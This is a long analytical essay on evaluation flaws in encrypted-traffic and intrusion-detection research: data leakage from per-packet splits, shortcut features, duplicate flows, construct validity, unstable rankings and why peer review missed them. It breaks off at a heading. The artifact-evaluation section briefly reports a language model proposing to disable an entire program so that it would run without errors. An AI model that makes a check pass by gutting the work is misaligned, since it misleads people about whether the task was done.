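In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (September 2026), Roy and Minu found similar problems in a new dataset of attacks on connected devices. The dataset has 3.6 million flows, most of them from 126 capture sessions. One computer sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one type of attack that reroutes other devices' traffic. The dataset's creators also recorded each type of attack in its own period, so the date alone is a strong clue to the type of attack.

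Roy and Minu trained LightGBM on different sets of features. They split the data by keeping each capture session together or by assigning flows at random.

| Features | Macro-F1, sessions kept together | Macro-F1, random flows | Attack recall, sessions kept together | Attack recall, random flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 88.4% | 88.0% | 80.6% | 93.5% |
| Same, without host addresses | 88.1% | 88.0% | 79.7% | 93.7% |
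| Traffic behaviour only | 92.6% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 94.5% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

With timestamps, LightGBM scored over 99% even when no session was in both the training and test data. Splitting the data by session can't remove this shortcut, because different sessions of the same attack come from the same few days. Host addresses made little difference even though a single computer carried out the attacks, probably because other features contain the same information.

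The random split raised attack recall by up to 14 points, but macro-F1 stayed flat or fell, except for a tiny rise with timestamps. In the behaviour-only test, precision on attacks fell from 86.8% to 73.4%, so the extra detections came with many more false alarms. A researcher who checked only macro-F1 would have missed the effect. The test sets of the two splits contain different mixtures of traffic, so leakage may not explain the whole change in recall.

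Some of Roy and Minu's other conclusions have weaker support. They report that models generalise better from behaviour alone, but the behaviour-only score had a standard deviation of eight points over three random splits, twice the improvement. They also report that recall for one covert attack, in which malware contacts its operator through ordinary-looking name lookups, fell from 28% to zero without "identity shortcuts". That test removed ports and application data as well as addresses, so removing the addresses may not have caused the drop.

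Research on language models has a form of leakage that a better split can't always prevent. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. Leakage was present or likely in 47 papers (65%). It affected 15 throughout and five in part, and was likely in the other 27.

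"Likely" means that the reviewers thought leakage highly probable but had no explicit evidence. Their example is a test dataset that was already on the internet when a company collected web pages to train the model. Companies often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included the test dataset. Leakage was confirmed in 20 of the 72 papers, or 28%. Authors discussed the problem in nine of those 20 papers, but in only one of the 27 with likely leakage.

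To measure the effect of leakage, Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code. This raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger effect in ET-BERT, where a per-packet split meant that nearly every test packet had closely related packets in the training data.

### What is different about security

In security, an opponent can exploit a shortcut. An attacker who knows that a detector relies on unclosed connections can close them with almost no effort. Arp and colleagues therefore want researchers to assume an attacker who studies the system and adapts to it. The targets of surveillance adapt too. Tor can now divide a visit's traffic between two guards, so that each sees only part of it. Shadbeh and colleagues found that this reduced the attack's recall to 52% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, although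 recall still reached 88% for a guard with a faster connection, which attracts more of the traffic.

Real attack data are also hard to obtain. Recordings from a company's network can expose private communications and the network's layout, and removing the sensitive parts makes the recordings less useful for research. Most public datasets therefore come from small test networks, where one computer may launch every attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá, who surveyed 89 public datasets, cite evidence that many denial-of-service attacks in such data are unrealistic, in some cases because they would not have disrupted their target.

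Labelling is also difficult, because few people can tell by inspection whether a flow or an app is malicious. Researchers often use VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs, but the verdicts can conflict and change over time. A detector trained on these verdicts learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes. Critics of this research also rely on such tools. Arp and colleagues counted an app as malware if ten scanners flagged it. Jacobs and colleagues labelled their campus traffic with alerts from Suricata, an intrusion detection program, and treated flows without an alert as harmless, so the low score on that traffic partly measures disagreement with Suricata.

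### Whether disclosure is enough

A defender of the criticised papers could argue that many pitfalls are unavoidable, and harmless if disclosed. Arp and colleagues accept that researchers can't always prevent sampling bias, inaccurate labels or laboratory-only tests. Testing an attack on real users, for instance, may be unethical. Knowing about the pitfalls doesn't prevent all of them either. The 30 papers in the review included *TESSERACT* and the original Drebin paper, which Arp had led, and every paper had three or more pitfalls, at least in part.

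But some of the most damaging faults in traffic classification could have been avoided with little effort. Splitting by flow needs no new data, and a simple baseline takes seconds or minutes to run. In the survey of authors, 62% agreed that inappropriate measures are easy to avoid, while 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that leakage is.

Authors also seldom disclose these pitfalls. They discussed 22% of those that Arp and colleagues found, and 16% of those that Evertz and colleagues found. Even when authors disclose a pitfall, readers may not be able to correct for it. A reader who knows that a score of 97% came from a per-packet split can't tell whether a sound test would give 95% or 28%.

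Disclosing a flaw helps most when researchers also narrow their claim or measure the flaw's effect. Shadbeh and colleagues state that their monitored visits were automated and made up about one visit in eleven, so readers know what their precision figure covers. When researchers can't rule out leakage, they can test a deliberate leak, as Evertz and colleagues did, to estimate roughly how much the score might be inflated.

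## What a benchmark score can support

A score of 98% on a public dataset shows only that the model's answers matched the dataset's labels on 98% of the test items. Researchers who report such a score usually conclude that their method can classify encrypted traffic, and can do so better than earlier methods. That conclusion needs five further premises, and findings about traffic classifiers count against all of them.

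### From the score to the claim

| Premise | Findings that count against it |
|---|---|
| The labels are right | In the 5G recordings, background traffic has the label of the application on screen. In many datasets, identical flows have different labels. |
| The test items are new to the model | Per-packet splits put packets from one flow in both training and test data. Many datasets also contain exact copies of the same packet sequence. |
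| The score reflects the ability the paper names | YaTC did as well on random bytes as on ciphertext. By one count, 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016 were unencrypted. |
| The data resemble the place of use | Scores fell on unfamiliar servers and computers, and after a change of key exchange. |
| The ranking of methods carries over | Six models changed places on TLS-120 when the split changed. |

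Only the claim that a method beats its rivals depends on the premise about ranking. A method could work well on real networks even if the benchmark ranked it incorrectly.

A single fault can undermine several premises. When a model uses sequence numbers under a per-packet split, the test packets aren't really new, and the score measures how well the model recognises connections rather than websites. Splitting by flow fixes both problems, but it doesn't correct wrong labels or make the servers representative.

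Small doubts also add up, because the full conclusion needs every premise. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% (0.9^5) sure that all five hold. Independence is doubtful here, since one carelessly made dataset tends to make several premises false at once.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem when testing things like personality, which nobody can measure directly. They call these things constructs, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is said to measure.

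Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, applied the idea to machine learning. They describe a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts to represent some task or ability. Their title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. They argue that a finite dataset can't represent a general ability such as "visual understanding", just as a museum can't represent the whole world. They also argue that researchers often choose tasks because the data are easy to get. They do not object to benchmarks for narrow, practical tasks.

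"Encrypted traffic classification" is a similarly broad name. ISCXVPN2016 contains traffic that members of one laboratory generated about ten years ago. A sound score on it could support a claim about that kind of traffic, but paper titles usually make broader claims.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) lists several narrower kinds of validity that are relevant to construct validity, and each has a counterpart in traffic classification.

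| Kind of validity | Question | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Telling 120 websites apart looks like a test of website recognition, even when sequence numbers give away the answers |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the ability? | 120 websites recorded on one network leave out most of the web |
| Ecological | Does it resemble real conditions? | Scripts in a laboratory browse differently from people |
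| Predictive | Does the score forecast later performance? | A model trained in one week should still work in the next |
| Convergent | Do tests of the same ability agree? | A model that does well on one set of websites should do well on another |
| Discriminant | Is the score unrelated to other abilities? | A lookup table of sequence numbers should score badly |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an accepted outside measure? | A model's labels should match those an operator has verified |

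*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates convergent and discriminant validity with mathematical reasoning, for which many benchmarks exist. If these benchmarks all measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). The per-packet test on TLS-120 lacks discriminant validity, because a lookup table of sequence numbers would pass it.

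Researchers in other fields often neglect these questions too. Bean and 28 other reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The standard for evidence of construct validity was also low. A paper could meet it, for example, by suggesting that its benchmark's design captured what users want.

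### Which step fails

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion but not another. It divides the inference from a score to a broad claim into steps, each with its own conditions.

- Generalization extends the score to new data of the same kind. It is safe if the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.
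- Extrapolation extends it to other datasets and other metrics for the same task.
- Conceptualization extends it to the task as people describe it in words, such as "image classification".
- A decision to use the model for some purpose also requires that its scores reflect what the user values, that it treats subgroups fairly, and that it does no wider harm.

A score from a per-packet split does not support a claim of generalization, the most modest of these steps. Packets from one flow are not independent, so the score does not predict accuracy on new flows, even from the same websites and recording sessions. The post-quantum key exchange did not affect generalization, since YaTC was still almost perfect on new visits that used the key exchange it had trained on, but YaTC failed to extrapolate to traffic with a different handshake.

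Evidence for each step may still not add up to evidence for the whole route. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Even when the evidence for each of two inferences is good enough for its purpose, the evidence for the longer inference that combines them may not be, because the conclusion of the first may not be the starting point of the second.

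Suppose one team shows with a sound split that a model recognises the websites in TLS-120. An operator then retrains the model on its own customers' traffic and finds that it reliably identifies video calls. Both results concern "encrypted traffic" and may be correct. But the operator's result would hold even if the benchmark result were false, so together they do not show that a high score on TLS-120 predicts success on a working network. Showing that it does would require testing whether models with higher benchmark scores also do better for operators. Reynolds recommends checking whether two studies match in the system they tested, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Reynolds concedes that older validity theory can already accommodate this point, and presents the step-by-step check as the new part.

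### A nearest-neighbour rule on 15 tasks

A simple baseline helps show how much ability a benchmark requires. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues tested one of the simplest possible rules on 12 datasets and 15 tasks. The rule gives a new flow the label of the most similar flow in the training set. It compares flows by the size, direction and timing of up to the first 30 packets that contain data.

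Similarity is measured by adding up the differences at each position. If one flow starts with packets of 500 and 1,400 bytes and another with packets of 510 and 1,380, their sizes differ by 10 + 20 = 30 bytes. The researchers tried different settings on validation data to choose how much direction and timing should count and, for most of the datasets, how many packets to use. They also tried a version that takes a vote among all training flows within a certain distance.

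The rule averaged 2.88 percentage points below the best published result. It was ahead or less than 1.5 points behind on nine tasks, and it trailed by 4.9 to 9.4 points on the other six. The table gives examples from both groups, with weighted F1 for the two mobile-app rows and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset and task | Best published result | Nearest neighbour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
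| UTMOBILENET21, mobile apps | 81.9% | 84.1% | +2.2 |
| MIRAGE19, Android apps | 80.1% | 80.8% | +0.7 |
| CIC-IDS-2017, network attacks | 99.9% | 99.8% | −0.1 |
| ISCXVPN2016, VPN or not | 93.0% | 91.6% | −1.4 |
| ISCXVPN2016, applications | 79.9% | 74.2% | −5.7 |
| CESNET-QUIC22, web services | 80.9% | 72.9% | −8.0 |
| UCDAVIS19, traffic made by people | 80.5% | 71.1% | −9.4 |

The rule did worst where the test data differed most from the training data. On CESNET-QUIC22, the test flows came from later weeks than the training flows. On UCDAVIS19, scripts generated the training flows and people generated the test flows. That test has only 83 flows, so a gap of 9.4 points is about eight flows.

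The best published model on ISCXVPN2016 also used payloads, many of which were unencrypted. The nearest-neighbour rule scored six to ten points higher than a neural network that used only packet sequences.

A lead over this rule is not necessarily evidence for deep learning. LightGBM had the best result on CESNET-QUIC22, and a random forest had the best on AppClassNet, where the rule trailed by 7.3 points. Jerabek and colleagues also tried to reproduce each team's data preparation but used the teams' published scores instead of rerunning the models, so differences of a point or less mean little.

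### Copies of the same flow

The rule does well partly because the datasets contain many duplicate flows. In more than half of the 12 datasets, over 50% of the flows had exactly the same packet sequence as another flow. After a random split, a test flow often has an exact match in the training set, which the rule only has to find. The rule did better on datasets with a larger share of copies whose labels matched (a rank correlation of 0.74). This correlation doesn't prove that copies caused the high scores, but they are a natural explanation because the rule works by finding close matches.

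Duplicate flows are separate connections that look the same, so a per-flow split can put them in both the training and test sets. They occur because programs follow fixed protocols, many people request the same resources, and automatic updates repeat the same exchange. Duplicates are more common among short flows but also occur among flows of 30 packets or more.

Whether such copies make a test unfair depends on what the score is meant to show. An update program may send the same sequence tomorrow as it did today, and a classifier that has memorized it will then identify the program correctly in real use. Jerabek and colleagues accept this and object only to copies that the evaluation creates or makes more common than they would be in use. They recommend splitting training and test data by time, or by server or network.

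On CIC-DoHBrw, a dataset of encrypted lookups of internet addresses, the rule scored 98.7% with a random split of flows and 79.6% when the training and test data involved different lookup servers. As with other tests on new servers, part of the drop may come from differences in server behavior rather than from the loss of copies shared between the training and test data.

On CESNET-QUIC22, the rule scored 79.4% under a random split. When the researchers trained it on the first week, it scored 75.5%, 71.9% and 71.0% in the following three weeks. Google changed the certificates for most of its services in the first of those three weeks, which altered the traffic. Sharma and colleagues saw no such decline on this dataset, but they trained on the earliest 70% of the flows, which included some recorded after the certificate change.

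### When copies have different labels

Identical flows with different labels limit how well any classifier can do. If it sees only the packet sequence, it has to give all the copies the same answer, and the best it can do is to choose the commonest label. The highest possible accuracy is therefore

(unique flows + copies whose labels agree + flows with the commonest label in each conflicting group) / all flows

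Imagine a test set of 1,000 flows. The sequences of 600 are unique, and another 300 have copies that all share their label. The remaining 100 form two groups of identical flows. One group has 40 flows labelled "chat" and 20 labelled "email", and the other has 25 labelled "video" and 15 labelled "chat". A perfect classifier would get 40 right in one group and 25 in the other, so its accuracy would be

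(600 + 300 + 40 + 25) / 1,000 = 96.5%

The other 35 errors are unavoidable with these inputs. More inputs could raise the accuracy limit. For example, the server address would help if the chat and email flows went to different servers. A model that scores 98% on this test must be using something besides the packet sequence, and its designers should find out what.

In the real datasets, the limit was usually 98% or higher, and the lowest was 93.5%, for UTMOBILENET21. Most published scores are well below these limits, so conflicting labels explain little of the remaining error. On CESNET-QUIC22, for example, the limit is 99.6% and the best published score is 80.9%.

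The limits are more useful for identifying benchmarks where scores have almost no room to improve. On CIC-IDS-2017, CIC-DoHBrw and EdgeIIoTset, which all involve detecting attacks or malicious traffic, the nearest-neighbour rule came within 0.15 points of the limit. A new model that uses the same inputs can't do meaningfully better on these datasets.

Jerabek and colleagues found that 52.4% of malicious flows in CIC-IDS-2017 had an identical benign flow. A detector that flagged all of these malicious flows would also flag their benign matches. It would raise false alarms on at least 9.12% of benign traffic, far too many for an operator to investigate.

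But a detector has to raise that many false alarms only if it must catch every attack. The accuracy limit for the same dataset is 99.97%, so choosing the most common label for each sequence would misclassify only 0.03% of flows. About a fifth of the flows are malicious, so even if all of these errors were missed attacks, the detector would miss only about one attack in 700. If both figures rest on the same inputs, nearly all the false alarms come from sequences that are almost always benign, and a detector could ignore those sequences and still miss few attacks.

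### Do benchmarks at least rank methods correctly?

A defender of benchmarks could concede that every score, including the 98%, is too high, but still argue that the best model on the benchmark is the best model elsewhere. Results on ImageNet give this argument some support. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets, accuracy fell but the order of the models hardly changed. On one version of the new test set, none of the 11 best models moved by more than one place.

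As further support, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a finding that the ImageNet scores of 16 models almost perfectly predicted how the models ranked on other image tasks. They also cite six learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet and brought similar gains when researchers trained them on a different collection of images.

Zhao and colleagues re-tested traffic models with both a per-packet and a per-flow split, which allows a similar comparison. The ranks below are based on the models' accuracy on single packets, with unfrozen encoders.

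| Model | TLS-120, per-packet | TLS-120, per-flow | ISCXVPN2016 applications, per-packet | ISCXVPN2016 applications, per-flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ET-BERT | 2 (tied) | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| NetMamba | 2 (tied) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| TrafficFormer | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| netFound | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For the model rankings on TLS-120 under the per-packet and per-flow splits, it is −0.46, so models that did better under one split tended to do worse under the other. It is still −0.46 without Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder.

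With only six models, random orders would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about a third of the time, so the result can only illustrate the problem. On the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, the correlation is slightly positive, at 0.20, and it rises to 0.60 without Pcap-Encoder. The top three per-packet scores on TLS-120 are within a point of each other, so their order means little. It would be wrong to say that per-packet splits reverse rankings in general, but the figures give no reason to trust those rankings either.

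With frozen encoders, the models ranked in the same order on both tasks and under both splits. From best to worst, they were Pcap-Encoder, TrafficFormer, YaTC, ET-BERT, NetMamba and netFound. This is probably because a frozen encoder can't adapt to the leak. Unfreezing it lets each model learn to recognise flows, and the per-packet ranking then depends partly on how well each model does this.

This would also explain the contrast with ImageNet. The old and new ImageNet tests measured much the same ability, though the new one had slightly harder pictures. The two traffic splits measure different abilities, because only one of them rewards recognising a flow. Models can keep their ranking when a test gets harder, but there is little reason to expect this when the test measures something different. The closest equivalent for ImageNet would be a new test without some cue that certain models use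 more than others.

Rankings can also differ between datasets even when the splits are sound. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, AppScanner beat the neural network under every split of the 5G recordings and lost to it under every split of CESNET-QUIC22. This comparison covers only two methods and two datasets, but it is a reason for caution about rankings based on a single dataset.

### Two automated checks

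Researchers have started to automate the search for shortcuts, which would help if reviewers or designers could run the check before trusting a score. Of two programs from 2026, BiasSeeker examines the dataset, and ShortcutCatcher examines how a model behaves on a second dataset.

BiasSeeker ranks the packet fields by how much each reveals about the label, and Wang and colleagues then sort the top ones into three categories. Some, such as addresses and the SNI, identify the source directly. Others, such as sequence numbers and timestamps, have arbitrary starting values and can be replaced by the difference between consecutive packets. The rest, such as the TCP window size, depend mainly on network conditions.

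Wang and colleagues reason that a model can use a field as a shortcut only if the field is associated with the label, so shortcuts should appear near the top of the list. But some fields are associated with the label only in combination. Suppose two fields are each 0 or 1 equally often, and a flow is chat when they match and video when they differ. Together the fields determine the label, but neither is associated with it alone, so BiasSeeker would give both the lowest possible score.

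The researchers also hid suspect fields and retrained two classifiers. Randomising addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's accuracy on ISCXVPN2016 from 88.5% to 78.2%. Because the training and test data still came from the same dataset, the drop shows that those fields helped on that dataset, but not that they would fail on another network.

*ShortcutCatcher* (Zhao, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tests that directly. Four of the five researchers who re-tested ET-BERT and the other pre-trained models also worked on this paper. Their program trains a model on one dataset and finds the five features the model relies on most. It removes each feature in turn, retrains the model, and measures accuracy on a verification set from another time or network. It then permanently drops the feature whose removal gave the highest accuracy, and repeats the process. A third dataset, not used to choose the features,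 provides the final score.

On the service types in ISCXVPN2016, a random forest had a macro-F1 of 88.0% on test data from the same period as its training data, but 11.0% on later recordings. After ShortcutCatcher removed features, the score on later recordings was 43.7%. On TLS-120, the score on later traffic stayed at 69.2% after the same procedure. When the researchers also replaced the addresses and shifted the timestamps in the later traffic, a random forest scored 9.5% before the removals and 20.5% after them.

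That last test is partly circular. The researchers changed the addresses and timestamps because they already suspected them, and the program then found them unreliable. But the test also revealed, unexpectedly, that in two collections of app traffic every packet in a flow had the same TCP checksum, so the checksum identified the flow. This happened because the recording computers had left the real calculation to their network hardware. The fault came to light because the researchers had to recalculate the checksums after changing the addresses.

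Zhao, Boffa and colleagues write that ShortcutCatcher gives the performance to expect in real use. Their experiments do not support so strong a claim, because the different network was a simulation. They acknowledge elsewhere that the program can fit one verification set too closely, and that removing features one at a time can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination. The program also keeps any shortcut that works in both the training data and the verification set. If both came from the same laboratory, with each application on its own computer, it would keep the features that identify the computer.

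## Why reviewing did not catch the problem sooner

Papers on several of the models whose scores later collapsed had passed peer review at selective conferences. The reviewers could have asked whether packets from one connection appeared in both the training and test data, but either none did or the answer did not stop publication.

### How the split spread

Zhao and colleagues compared eight pre-trained models that preceded their own. The table lists them with the places where they appeared.

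| Model | Where it appeared | What it classifies | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | ITU Kaleidoscope 2020 (telecommunications) | Flows | Per-flow |
| ET-BERT | Web Conference 2022 | Packets and flows | Per-packet |
| PacRep | KDD 2022 (data mining) | Packets | Per-packet |
| YaTC | AAAI 2023 (artificial intelligence) | Flows | Unknown |
| netFound | Preprint, 2023 | Flows | Per-flow |
| NetMamba | ICNP 2024 (network protocols) | Flows | Per-flow |
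| PTU | ICNP 2024 (network protocols) | Packets | Per-packet |
| TrafficFormer | IEEE Security and Privacy 2025 | Flows | Per-packet |

The split mostly follows from what the model classifies. If each example is a whole flow, shuffling the examples at random gives a per-flow split automatically, so PERT, netFound and NetMamba may have avoided the leak unintentionally. If each example is a packet, the same routine shuffle creates the leak. Zhao and colleagues write that all earlier work on single packets split the data this way. They also list TrafficFormer as a flow classifier but record a per-packet split for it, so it doesn't fit the pattern.

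*Deep Packet* used a per-packet split in 2017, so the practice predates ET-BERT. PTU and TrafficFormer both kept ET-BERT's training task of predicting hidden bytes and also split by packet, which suggests that their designers took the split from ET-BERT along with the rest of the design. The table can't confirm this because it lists what each team did but not where the idea came from. PacRep appeared in the same year as ET-BERT and uses a language model trained on ordinary text, so its designers may have chosen the split independently.

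Reviewers could not always tell from a paper how its data had been split or filtered. Zhao and colleagues looked for missing details in the authors' code, but they still could not determine how YaTC's data was split. ET-BERT's code discards every packet shorter than 80 bytes, which the paper does not mention.

### The pull of comparability

If a newcomer in 2023 had tested a model on single packets from TLS-120, split the data by flow and scored 40%, the result would have been respectable, since the best of the five earlier models later reached 43.7% under a per-flow split. But ET-BERT's published score on the same dataset was above 97%, and a reviewer who compared the two numbers would probably have concluded that the new model didn't work.

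Peer review helps create pressure to use standard benchmarks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that research communities decide which shared tasks matter partly through their reviewing norms. Once reviewers expect a result on a certain benchmark, with the data prepared in the usual way, a paper without one looks incomplete.

The newcomer could rerun the older models under the strict split, so that readers compare a score of 40% with 28% for ET-BERT instead of 97%. This takes time and computing power. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, pre-trained models took between two and 500 times as long to train as a random forest. The newcomer also has to run a rival's model well enough that nobody can blame its low score on poor settings.

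Leaving competing models out of a comparison takes less work but weakens the paper. Sharma and colleagues did not run ET-BERT because their data contain no payload bytes, and they chose not to report its published scores alongside their own. They therefore could not say how their model compares with the best-known ones, which they list as a limitation.

### The incentive argument

According to the incentive argument, the per-packet split spread because it produced high scores, and high scores helped papers get published. This doesn't require anyone to cheat. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a population of honest laboratories that use different methods. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often, and their students are more likely to start laboratories of their own. Over time, methods in the model get worse and false findings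 become more common. Replication slows the decline but does not stop it.

A calculation shows how this could work with data splits. Suppose half of all submitted papers use a leaking split, and reviewers accept 30% of them but only 20% of papers with a stricter split, because the leaking papers report better scores. The leaking split then appears in 60% of published papers. If the next round of authors copy their splits from published papers at random, that share rises to 69%, and then to 77% a round later. If reviewers accepted both kinds of paper equally often, copying alone would leave the share at about half.

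Smaldino and McElreath's evidence comes mainly from the behavioural sciences. Researchers there had known since 1962 that many studies were too small to detect the effects under study, yet reviews covering more than 50 years found no detectable improvement. Small studies are cheap and can still produce publishable findings by chance. Smaldino and McElreath call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and say a model is needed to show that the argument is logically sound. Their model does not show that the same thing happened in traffic classification.

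Selection can favor a research method only if methods vary, researchers pass them on, and the choice of method affects success. Traffic researchers did use different splits, and they probably copied designs from each other, but there is no evidence that a strict split made publication harder. In 2024, ICNP accepted both NetMamba, which used a strict split, and PTU, which did not. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because NetMamba classifies whole flows, on which a model can score well without the leak, so the strict split put it at little disadvantage. A fair test would need the rejected papers, which a survey of published models can't include.

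### Missing knowledge or honest copying

Perhaps the authors and reviewers didn't know enough about networks. Most of the models in the table borrow their design from language or image processing, where examples may have no equivalent of a sequence number. Machine-learning reviewers could have treated packets as independent examples without realising how closely packets in the same flow resemble each other.

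The way designers prepared their data supports this explanation. PacRep set addresses and ports to zero, PTU removed addresses and checksums, and TrafficFormer randomised addresses and ports. The designers were evidently trying to stop their models from memorising connections, but they overlooked the less obvious identifiers. This counts against the idea that they knowingly exploited the leak. It is weaker evidence against the influence of incentives in general, since researchers under pressure for high scores would still remove any identifier that a reviewer was likely to notice.

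However, missing knowledge is a poor explanation for why PTU and TrafficFormer passed review at a networking conference and a security conference, where reviewers should know what a TCP sequence number is. As Sharma and colleagues point out, machine-learning researchers had long known that related examples belong on the same side of a train-test split. To find the fault, a reviewer had to connect these two pieces of knowledge.

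The simplest explanation for why the split persisted is that researchers copied it in good faith. A team that builds on ET-BERT has a good reason to keep its data preparation, because changing it would make the comparison unfair. Copying doesn't explain how the split began, though, and if authors copy a method because it gets published, copying is hard to separate from incentives.

The three explanations predict different things.

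| Evidence | If incentives mattered most | If knowledge was missing | If authors copied a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the authors' experiments | They tried both splits and reported the higher score | They never considered another split | They took the split from existing code |
| Authors with a networking background | Use the leaking split as often as others | Use it less often | Use it if the code they reuse does |
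| Review reports | Reviewers ask for higher scores | Reviewers don't mention the split | Reviewers ask for the usual test |
| Papers after the 2025 critiques | The weak test stays in the main results | The weak test soon disappears | The weak test lasts until popular code changes |

Researchers could measure the effect on reviewers by sending some of them a paper with a leaking split and a score of 97%, sending others the same paper with a strict split and a score of 40%, and comparing the recommendations. No known study has done this for traffic classification or examined the reviews of these papers. On present evidence, missing knowledge and copying could be enough to explain the published record. Incentives may explain why so few people checked, but nobody has measured how much they mattered.

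### Why rerunning the code does not help

Security conferences increasingly use artifact evaluation, in which volunteers check a paper's code and data and award badges. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* describes the highest badge as showing that independent evaluators reproduced a paper's key claims using the authors' materials.

An evaluator of this kind would not have found the leak in ET-BERT. The evaluator would download the data, run the script that shuffles the packets, train the model and get nearly the published score, because rerunning the code reproduces the leak. Zhao and colleagues followed much the same steps when they tested ET-BERT with its original per-packet split, and they measured a macro-F1 of 96.8%, compared with the published 97.4%. A badge could even help the leak spread, because other researchers are more likely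 to build on code that works.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues warn in a footnote to *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023) that errors in code carry over into a study that reruns it. They examined 744 machine-learning papers published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60% came without code, and 56% of the available code failed to run. They also recorded whether each paper split its data in an explicit, repeatable way, but a per-packet split can meet both conditions.

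The introduction of evaluation committees in 2020 made no statistically significant difference to how often authors released code, but code that had passed an evaluation was more likely to run than other code. Working code also helps critics, as Zhao and colleagues' re-test shows, so evaluation is useful even though it can't detect a bad split.

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues tried to automate part of the work with language models in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (March 2026). One component estimates from a paper and its instructions whether the code is likely to run, and another tries to install and run it. Together they judged 72% of 126 papers correctly, slightly below the 74% they would have scored by calling all the code unusable. However, the system also produced working installations for more than a quarter of the usable code. In one trial, the language model proposed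 disabling an entire program so that it would run without errors.

A third component checks for the ten pitfalls that Arp and colleagues described in security research. It compares a language model's internal response to a paper with its responses to descriptions of papers that do and don't have a given pitfall. It was right at least 90% of the time for seven of the pitfalls, but did little better than guessing for biased parameter selection.

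Heye and colleagues could not test the component on data snooping, the category that includes the per-packet split, or on sampling bias. Training required at least five papers with each pitfall and five without it, and their collection of 30 fell short for these two. The results for the other pitfalls are also uncertain, since they used ten of the 30 papers to build the detectors. Because this component reads only the paper, it would miss a split that appears only in the code. But the language model had only three billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence of how well a stronger model with access to the code would do.

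### Signs of correction

Peer review also helped correct the problem. SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, published Zhao and colleagues' critique in 2025. That same year, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published both TrafficFormer, with its per-packet split, and the survey by Wickramasinghe and colleagues that found no usable information in ciphertext. Reviewers at the same conference can evidently apply quite different standards.

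Some newer papers test their models more strictly. In *Traffic-CBM*, Jin, Jia and colleagues (2026) removed addresses and ports from the input of every method they compared, and removed the SNI from the CipherSpectrum recordings. They reran the older models on the same data and acknowledge that their own is not always the best. It had a macro-F1 of 72.2% on CSTNET-TLS1.3, compared with 89.3% for NetMamba. They were willing to report this lower score partly because they present their model as easier to interpret. Their description of how they split the data doesn't mention keeping recordings or computers apart, so shortcuts based on these may remain.

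*NetCoFi* reports main results on six datasets, and for one of them, the botnet dataset CTU-13, it does not divide any recording between training and test data. Its rerun of pre-trained ET-BERT on CSTNET-TLS1.3 gives a macro-F1 of 59.1%, far below the published 97%, so new models have a lower score to beat. The paper presents per-flow tests modelled on those of Zhao and colleagues separately, as an additional check. In these tests, NetCoFi has a macro-F1 of 49.3% on whole flows from the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, behind YaTC at 52.6% and ET-BERT at 52.5%. The accompanying discussion covers only TLS-120, where NetCoFi did better than NetMamba.

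Five of NetCoFi's six authors also worked on the critique by Yu and colleagues, which appeared in the same month. The critique reported large drops in performance on ISCXVPN2016 when the training and test data came from different computers, but NetCoFi includes no such test on that dataset. The five shared authors knew about the problem, so ignorance can't easily explain the omission. They may have needed to compare their results with earlier work, or they may have finished the experiments before the critique. One team is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

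The reruns also disagree with each other. *Traffic-CBM* reports a macro-F1 of 97.2% on a version of CipherSpectrum for FS-Net, a 2019 neural network that reads packet lengths, while *NetCoFi* reports 5.0% for it on CipherSpectrum. For AppScanner, the figures are 93.2% and 6.0%. The two teams prepared the data differently, and the methods may have received different numbers of packets. But with differences this large, a reader can't rely on either comparison without knowing exactly how the older methods were run.

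The older practice of splitting data randomly by packet may not have ended. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (September 2026) says that many existing studies use such splits, but it doesn't say how many of those studies appeared after the critiques.

### What reviewers could require

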